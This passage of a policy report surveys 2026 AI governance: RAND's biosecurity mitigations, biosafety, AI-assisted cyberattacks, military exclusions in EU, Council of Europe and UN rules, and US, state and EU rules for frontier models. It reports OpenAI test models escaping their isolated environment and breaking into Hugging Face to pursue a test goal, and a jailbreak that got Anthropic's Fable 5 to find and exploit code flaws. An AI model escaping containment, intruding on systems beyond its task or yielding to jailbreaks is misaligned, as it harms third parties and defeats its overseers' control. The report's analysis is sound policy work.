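The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk research applies at the next step, the research itself. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes its case-by-case oversight of borderline work. He also notes that its ban on dangerous work covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. The policy works through federal grants, so it cannot control a secret laboratory.

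Detection is the last chance to limit the harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Surveillance and outbreak response still have an advantage over the earlier steps because they work whether or not AI played any part.

### RAND's nine mitigations

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy that tries to make these separate safeguards work together. Guerra, its lead author, describes the current ones as fragmented across companies, governments and countries. The strategy has nine mitigations:

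- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems;
- one expands the screening of products and customers to cover more of the materials a weapon would need;
- two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments;
- three deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks.

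The strategy covers only catastrophes about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and focuses mainly on stopping a release. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with science close to America's. A lone attacker may fail for lack of information or materials, but a state can usually get both, so defenders have to convince it that an attack would fail or that investigators would trace it. Model safeguards alone, Guerra says, "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program".

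Specialised safeguards may not be enough if an attacker deals with several AI companies, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers, each of which sees something ambiguous. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the pattern becomes recognisable only when somebody combines the signals. RAND concludes that this requires a central system for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide.

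This responsibility gap lies within biology. The AI company's biosecurity team, the DNA supplier and the equipment seller are all watching for the same hazard. Each has some responsibility for its own records, but nobody is responsible for the combined records. A biosecurity agency could fill the gap without knowing anything about cyberattacks. RAND's argument does not settle whether people working on different hazards should also share warnings with each other.

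The finding comes from an analysis of how attackers would have to behave rather than a trial with real records, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms a pooled system would raise. If one customer in a million were planning an attack, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent customer in a thousand, it would flag about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Human investigators could cope with that if the checks were quick and discreet, but suppliers would also have to hand over confidential information about ordinary research.

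By RAND's own timetable, the hardest of the nine mitigations will take more than four years to build, so the full set won't be available soon. Several also lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. There may be some time to build them, since Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

### Accidents

Most of these safeguards are designed to stop people who intend harm. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (GovAI, August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that AI policy has focused on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. Specialists call protection against misuse "biosecurity" and the management of accidents and errors "biosafety".

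Sudarshan and Hersman start from the record of laboratory accidents, which have happened in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI allows more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, so the total number of accidents may rise even if each experiment is no riskier than before. They worry particularly about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new companies and under-resourced laboratories that may mean no harm but handle dangerous materials without proper safety systems.

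Several of RAND's mitigations depend on malicious intent, so they may not prevent an accident at such a laboratory. A small company with a genuine project would probably pass a customer check and might qualify for managed access to a powerful model. The threat of attribution would not deter its staff, who do not expect to cause an outbreak. A system that looks for suspicious patterns might not flag the company. Early warning and rapid response would still help, because an escaped virus spreads the same way as one released on purpose.

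Some existing safeguards do cover accidents. The US research policy applies regardless of the scientist's intent, so it covers some of the most dangerous accidents in federally funded work. Reporting systems for laboratory incidents also exist, and GovAI wants to build on them. The gap in coverage is mainly in AI-specific policy and in laboratories outside the reach of funders. Sudarshan and Hersman also accept that accidents usually do less damage than deliberate attacks could, and they present biosafety as a foundation for biosecurity, not a replacement.

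The proposed remedies cover only biology. Developers would require biosafety certification before granting access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would collect AI-related incidents and near misses. Insurers, grant-makers and investors would check safety standards before committing money, and automated laboratories would have rules on physical containment and on when to halt an experiment for review. Certification is probably the easiest of these, since developers who already vet users for bad intentions could ask about safety at the same time, but it would not affect anyone who runs an open-weight model.

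### Cyberattack

Cyber defence has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) needs no rare material to use it. But a software maker can distribute a repair to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes months at best. Much therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders get access to a capable model first.

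AI companies can influence this by withholding a model, making it refuse risky cyber requests, or giving fuller access only to organisations they have vetted. OpenAI runs a vetted-access programme, and in July 2026 it admitted the AI platform Hugging Face to help strengthen the platform's defences, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*.

Under the long-standing custom of disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details once a fix is available. AI could strain this custom by finding flaws faster than volunteers and small companies can fix them. A cyber agency can help decide which fixes are most urgent, but it can't write them all.

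Figures from late 2026 suggest that restricted release has not kept AI away from attackers. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold.

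Many of the breaches in the Japanese figure probably involved AI, but the figure also includes breaches that did not, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This strongly supports specialised safeguards. If ordinary measures such as installing updates promptly and managing passwords properly stop most AI-assisted attacks, a cyber agency can be useful without authority over AI models. But the agency can't make every company follow its advice, and an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of companies will find those that don't.

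### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, warned that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model used only internally. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be separate from the internet, with certain safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. According to ITPro, they were looking for solutions to the test.

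To a cyber specialist, this was a serious but familiar incident. An intruder exploited flaws, used stolen credentials and reached private data, so the response was to repair the flaws, replace the credentials and inform the victim. Someone who studies loss of control would focus on the fact that the models had got past the barriers around them to reach a goal in a way their developer did not intend. OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. The planned remedies are also divided between stronger network protections for security, and changes to training and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning for alignment.

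Neither response would have been sufficient alone. A purely technical clean-up would have left the models with the same tendency to use unintended tools, and retraining them would not have helped Hugging Face users whose credentials had leaked.

The usual cyber safeguards also did not fit the event. Restricted release made no difference because the more capable model was still inside the company that built it. Vetted access is meant to exclude dangerous users, but here the user was the developer. A test of cyber capability, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, could have shown that these models were able to break into computer systems, but not necessarily that they would do so without instructions.

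OpenAI's report describes earlier signs. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways through an internal software store, and in early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. RAND's point about ambiguous signals may therefore apply within a single company. OpenAI also concluded that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. Those guardrails were not protecting the place where the most capable model was running.

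Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the event the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and asked for complete records so that independent researchers could investigate (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI carried out the review itself, with external advisers and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the breach, therefore had a large say in what the public learned about it.

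### The case for leaving it to specialists

The first argument for specialised safeguards is expertise. Judging whether a DNA sequence is dangerous takes different skills from judging whether a software flaw is urgent, so a general AI authority would have to hire experts in both or consult the agencies that already employ them. Repairing the screening software, for example, required people who knew how it worked.

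Much of the defence may not need to concern AI. The War on the Rocks article, written by a researcher who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, argues that AI cannot invent new viruses from nothing or let anyone make one without the biological supply chain. On this view, the main defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions for AI. The first premise looks less secure than the second, because the presenter of a RAND podcast (2026) refers to AI models that designed entirely new viruses, although these infect only bacteria. An attacker with a new design would still need materials, so the argument for guarding the supply chain still holds.

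Specialists can update software or warn suppliers without waiting for governments to negotiate, but their formal rules can be slow, which weakens speed as an argument for single-hazard safeguards. The American DNA policy, for example, came out 15 months after its deadline and will not take full effect for almost another year.

A better argument for separate rules for each hazard is that they assign clear duties. Under that policy, suppliers must screen orders, NIST must test the screening software, and the FBI receives reports. If a dangerous order gets through, investigators will know where to start. A single body in charge of every AI hazard could easily have vaguer duties, and it would have to choose between preparing for a pandemic and dealing with that week's cyberattacks.

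Biologists and their regulators could remedy all the gaps in biology described above. Congress could extend screening to private buyers, a biosecurity agency could pool warning signs, and developers could ask for proof of biosafety. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to leave to one group of specialists, because repairing the flaws and correcting the models' behaviour required different experts to work on the same event. OpenAI employed both kinds of expert. A government would need its cyber agency and its AI evaluators to share what they knew, and would have to decide which of them led the investigation.

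Legislators can also extend a specialist agency's duties into another risk area once they notice a problem there. Two sets of American bills from September 2026 would have the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency protect biotechnology infrastructure and genetic data, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. One would require a work plan within 45 days and a later evaluation of which critical areas of biotechnology remain unprotected. The bills would make the cyber agency responsible for guarding biological data against theft, but not for judging what an AI model could do with that data.

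## Civil AI rules that leave out military and security uses

Some of the broadest AI laws and agreements deal with many hazards but have exclusion clauses that take armed forces and intelligence services out of their scope. In the main AI texts, these clauses name a purpose or a subject, such as defence, rather than a product, such as missile guidance software, or an organisation, such as an army. A model's purpose can change while its weights stay the same, so the law can cover a model when a hospital uses it but not when an army does.

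### The European Union's clause

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company is involved. The Act's explanatory note on the clause, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, addresses systems that move between excluded and civilian uses.

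| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sold only for military or security use | Outside |
| Sold for both civil and military use | Inside, though a military user's own use stays outside |
| Built for the military, later used by police or civilians | Inside, and the new user must make sure it complies |
| Sold for civil use, later used by the military | Military use is outside, with or without modification |

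The word "exclusively" stops a company from escaping the Act just by winning a defence contract. The last row shows a larger gap. A defence ministry can retrain a system that met the civil requirements and remove its limits, and no authority under the Act has to examine the result. A developer that also sells to civilians must still meet the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models, but regulators don't learn through those duties what the ministry did with the system.

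The recital gives several reasons for the exclusion. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of the member states. International law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities, and security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules. The treaty argument concerns who may legislate, not how large the risk is, so the EU would have had trouble regulating intelligence services even if everyone had agreed that doing so would make people safer.

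Earlier drafts were less clear about how far the exclusion went. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) examined a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU. ECNL asked whether the exclusion would cover a system that a private firm built on its own initiative to sell to armed forces, and whether it would cover systems used in work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The final text excludes the privately built systems and probably also those used in work without lethal force.

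The AI Act covers police work to protect public security but not national security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice. For example, a counter-terrorism tool shared by a police force and an intelligence agency could fall both inside and outside the Act.

### The Council of Europe's opt-out

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention was signed in Vilnius in September 2024. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" it, on the understanding that the state respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention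 to its intelligence services, but not to its army.

The convention also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption". This is a slight overstatement, because exempt activities must still be consistent with international law. But a state that uses the exemption probably has no duty under the convention to show that it has met this condition.

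During the negotiations, ECNL (2023) pointed out that human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security, provided that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The convention could have followed the same model by covering intelligence agencies and allowing particular exceptions when justified. The opt-out instead lets governments avoid giving that justification, at least under this convention.

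### How the UN limit hardened in 2025

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Negotiators had tightened the limit on military subjects over the preceding summer.

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, from June, used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement that called for the two bodies. The revision gave the panel the task of assessing the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and did not expressly exclude military ones.

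In the United Nations draft of 24 June, the limit applied to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. The word "focuses" left some room for borderline subjects, and the draft still placed no express limit on the activities of the panel and dialogue. The draft of 17 July closed both gaps by stating that the resolution and the activities of the two bodies were "limited to the non-military domain". Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept that wording almost unchanged on 26 August.

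The panel's task stayed the same throughout, so the new preamble excludes part of a subject that the operative text still appears to cover. The panel can probably study how a terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen, since that isn't a military purpose. It would find it harder to justify studying how an army might do the same, although the scientific tests would be nearly identical. The Assembly may reconsider the terms at its session that begins in September 2027.

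Rival powers have sponsored UN texts with the same civilian limit. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 both focused on civilian AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. A Russian draft supporting the panel and dialogue, which a UN committee approved in November 2026, expressly excluded military use, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

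### Talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss military AI elsewhere. The oldest of these talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes as able to select and attack targets without human intervention. Many military uses of AI don't involve these weapons, some of which don't use AI.

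The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, as Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch urged states in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to follow this with a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

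Before the November review conference, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Those states could negotiate a treaty among themselves elsewhere, but the countries that objected could stay out of it.

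### The REAIM summits and the General Assembly

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, cover far more than autonomous weapons. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document that states may endorse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) traces the support for each document, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the states that have endorsed the latest document.

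| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

China declined to endorse the Seoul document mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. China did not endorse the A Coruña document either, even though it does not call for a binding agreement on that point, which an expert commission attached to the summits had recommended. The document also omits the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

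A third process, in the General Assembly, has wider support. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The resolution called for informal exchanges in Geneva, which is a modest step. A separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, and RSIS found that no nuclear-armed state had voted for it.

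In October 2026 the United States held that the UN was not the right place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

The summits and the Assembly are therefore missing some of the states most able to build military AI. The major military powers do take part in the weapons convention's talks, but each can veto the result.

### Uses that neither set of rules examines

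Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence, identify possible targets and plan logistics, according to TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (2026). A general-purpose model built for office work could be adapted for any of these tasks. Under an exclusion like the EU's, civil AI rules don't apply to the adapted system. The autonomous weapons talks also don't cover it as long as a person makes the final decision to attack.

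The Israeli army reportedly used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media notes that they supported the selection of targets and should not be confused with weapons that decide and attack without a human. A new protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore exclude such tools. Yet operators may come to approve a system's suggestions automatically, which would make the human decision that keeps the system outside the protocol talks little more than a formality.

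The REAIM principles, which include human responsibility, testing and risk assessment, apply to these tools, so this isn't strictly a scope gap. But no body is responsible for checking whether a state follows them, and states need to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", as quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The next summit, due in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027 according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026), may address the problem of adapted civilian models more directly. The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa* reports that the organisers plan to discuss standards for how governments deal with private technology providers.

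A state's own offensive use of AI is even harder to assign to an existing set of rules. Suppose the people in country C who download the model in the hypothetical case belong to C's army. The chemical half of their plan would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, whatever tools they used. No comparable treaty covers the cyber half. If A and B have civil AI laws with exclusions like the EU's, those laws do not apply to the army's use of the model. The autonomous weapons talks concern lethal systems, not intrusions into computer networks. General international law would still apply to the attack, and other governments could raise it in the UN's Global Mechanism, which deals with how states behave in cyberspace. But no institution would be responsible for examining the model.

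Military findings about civilian AI may also fail to reach developers and civil regulators. If military testers discover that a popular civilian model can plan a dangerous attack, they have a reason to keep quiet, because that capability may be useful to them. The exclusion clauses neither forbid nor require them to warn the developer or a civil regulator.

### How civil rules still affect defence

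In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) argues that clauses excluding military uses from civil AI rules protect armed forces from those rules less than officials assume. She calls the boundaries these clauses draw "porous" because the technology is dual-use. She compared the rules of five jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China, and the work of four international organisations.

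Much of the effect of civil rules on military AI comes through the market. A few companies dominate the most advanced general-purpose AI, so a rule that changes how they build models also changes what armed forces can buy. Competition law could break up a supplier, and privacy and copyright law could limit the data available for training. Policing rules that restrict domestic surveillance tools shrink the market for similar military tools and raise their price.

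The law of armed conflict governs military operations, but judges could also apply ordinary contract, criminal or liability law to what an armed force does outside them. Civil rules can also add cost or risk directly. For example, if a public register listed the civilian models that secret defence tools depend on, an adversary could learn where to look for weaknesses.

Cheverton recommends that military technical standards match civil ones as far as possible, and that defence ministries adopt civil methods for assessing risk and safety rather than simply resist civil regulation. Military and civil aircraft that use AI may have to share airspace, for example. NATO's standardisation office could work out which civil standards suit military use, although NATO cannot enforce them.

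PrimerAI, an AI company, sponsored the study, and Cheverton's main worry is that civil rules will hamper armed forces. Her argument still supports the view that partial rules can cover enough. If a developer makes a model more reliable to satisfy a civil regulator, an army that buys the model also gets the improvement. The size of this effect is unknown because she compared legal texts and did not measure changes in what ministries bought. The benefit is also greatest for qualities that every customer wants, such as reliability. Refusing to help with a cyberattack is different, because an army planning one would want that safeguard removed.

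### The case for keeping the rules separate

Secrecy is the most practical reason to keep military AI out of civil rules. Those rules often depend on disclosure, through registers, incident reports or outside audits, and a public account of a military system's failures would help an enemy. This is a good argument against publication but a weaker one against oversight, because an inspector with a security clearance could examine a system without publishing anything. Leaving military uses out of civil law also need not leave them unregulated. The United States already has separate federal rules for AI in defence and national security, according to Cheverton.

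Supporters of separation also point to the law of war, which already binds armed forces. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whether or not they use AI. States and individuals remain responsible for what their weapons do. A civil regulator would add little expertise on any of this. However, the ICRC warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it difficult for commanders to meet these duties. The law of war also has few rules on intelligence agencies' use of AI in peacetime.

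The last argument for exclusions is that countries would not reach agreement without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as necessary to satisfy several nations. The UN votes give this argument some support. The General Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024, as Cheverton reports, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution on military AI in 2025. Both countries might well have opposed a scientific panel with a military remit.

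Leaving out military uses does not guarantee agreement. The Russian draft of November 2026 excluded them and still divided the UN committee, with 79 states in favour and 57 against. The United States and the EU objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Leaving military AI out of civil rules also assumes that governments will deal with it elsewhere, but some governments that leave it out have resisted doing so. Russia's UN representative has said that his country sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States endorsed the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024, but it has since declined to endorse the third one and voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution.

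## National reviews, state laws and company policies for advanced models

Since 2023, US officials, state legislatures, the European Union, the Chinese government and AI companies have all written rules for advanced models. Most of these rules cover several risks, but each applies only in one jurisdiction or to a few companies. European lawmakers excluded national security from their civil AI rules, while US security agencies now run much of the review of civilian models.

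### Early access for the US government

Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers may show the US government a frontier model before releasing it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order's two main parts as classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency administers, and a review window before release. The window lasts up to 30 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that officials see the model before any other trusted partner does.

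The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as mainly about cyber risk, but the framework that officials completed under it in August may be broader. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a description of the covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That wording would include a general-purpose model with alarming skill in biology even if it were weak at hacking, but not a specialised tool for designing proteins. It is harder to tell what the reviewers test for, because the administration has not published the framework. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

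A secret trigger has some advantages over a published one. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* explains that a limit on computing power is easy to measure and known before training starts, but developers can stay just under it, and cheap adjustments after training can change a model's capabilities without crossing it. A classified test of capabilities is harder to game, but developers can't be sure whether their next model will meet the trigger. The article proposes using either trigger only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on the developer's release plans.

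Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and relies on voluntary cooperation, which the administration can't expect from Chinese laboratories. So even if country A in the hypothetical case were the United States, nobody would have reviewed the model whose weights the company published.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the government turned to compulsory measures. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more restricted model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

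On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models unless Anthropic had a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models that evening for everyone, including Americans, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The legal basis was shaky. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the department's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled technology they would reveal. The department's export bureau had also said that potential access to technology is not the same as release.

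People also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the jailbreak had shown, and that defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Lawfare reported in June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing its models reduced the risk very little, because attackers could use the others. The government should have acted against those models as well if its own view of the danger was right. The best defence of singling out Anthropic is probably that the company had refused to fix the problem voluntarily. A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

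The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Steptoe reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested Anthropic's new safety filter.

### A licensing system in practice

The United States has no formal licensing system for AI models. Just Security notes that the June order disclaims any such system, and argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Several observers think one exists anyway. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) describes an almost entirely ad hoc licensing regime whose rules officials seem to invent as they go. Lawfare's October analysis also describes the result as licensing in practice, and adds that OpenAI initially limited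 the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A developer would have an obvious reason to agree to such a request, because officials had shown that they could take a product off the market within hours. That power comes from outside the voluntary framework, and it gives the American system more force than most of the frameworks in this field.

A developer can't plan for rules it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. By July the government was discussing explicit cyber standards with the leading laboratories, according to Fortune, and Anthropic was working with officials and other companies on a common way to rate the seriousness of jailbreaks. Both efforts would make decisions more predictable, though mainly for cyber risk. A June article in Lawfare argued that Congress should decide whether frontier models need licences, and under what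 circumstances.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, names more hazards than the June order does. The president signed it on 29 September with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, whose commitments the White House now lists under SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

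- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The controls must deal with cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. The last clause closely fits the intrusion into Hugging Face, and it is the only part of the federal sequence that clearly applies to a model still inside the company that built it.

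The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

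President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that misses a deadline therefore risks embarrassment, and perhaps a less friendly hearing the next time it wants to release a model. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord.

### What security officials look for

RUSI sees the June events as part of a wider "securitisation" of frontier AI, in which decisions about who may use a model move out of open politics. Britain had made a similar move in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a criminal misuse team to work with the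 Home Office. The institute continued to fund alignment research, so its work still covered loss of control.

Dropping bias as a topic does little harm if the concern is dual-use AI, because few people would call a biased hiring tool dual-use. A focus on adversaries could do more harm if it leads officials to neglect accidents, the problem Sudarshan and Hersman raised about biology.

A national-security approach also affects whom a government protects. The June action treated foreigners as possible attackers, although they were just as likely to be victims of a cyberattack that the model made easier. Foreign defenders may have to wait for the tools they need. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

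The advantage of security agencies is that they have classified intelligence, staff with security clearances and the attention of ministers. Whether or not the Commerce Department's decision was right, the department made it in an evening, while a civil regulator might have taken months.

### Risk lists in state laws and the EU code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

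New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York amended the act to bring its text close to California's, so the two laws address much the same catastrophes. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, making it the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

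The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Hazard | White House Accord | California's SB 53 | EU code |
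|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack | Named | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Named |
| Loss of control | Alignment and unintended hacking | Escape from the control of developer or user | Named |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Not named | Not named | Named |
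| Other | None | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Other risks to health, safety, rights or society that the developer identifies |

California's list is narrower than it looks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The cheap, persistent attacks that British and Japanese authorities reported in late 2026 may do great damage in total, but each one is far below that threshold. The cyber clause also excludes a break-in in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human is overseeing the model. Both limits make sense for a law about catastrophes, and ordinary computer crime law covers the criminal. But the limits mean that "cyberattack" can refer to quite different events in two risk lists.

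The EU's list is the widest, because developers must look for serious risks beyond the four it names. The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, and it does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk from its safety duties. It therefore formally covers the Chinese and open models that the American framework leaves out, but it is doubtful that the EU could collect a fine from a laboratory with no office or assets in Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

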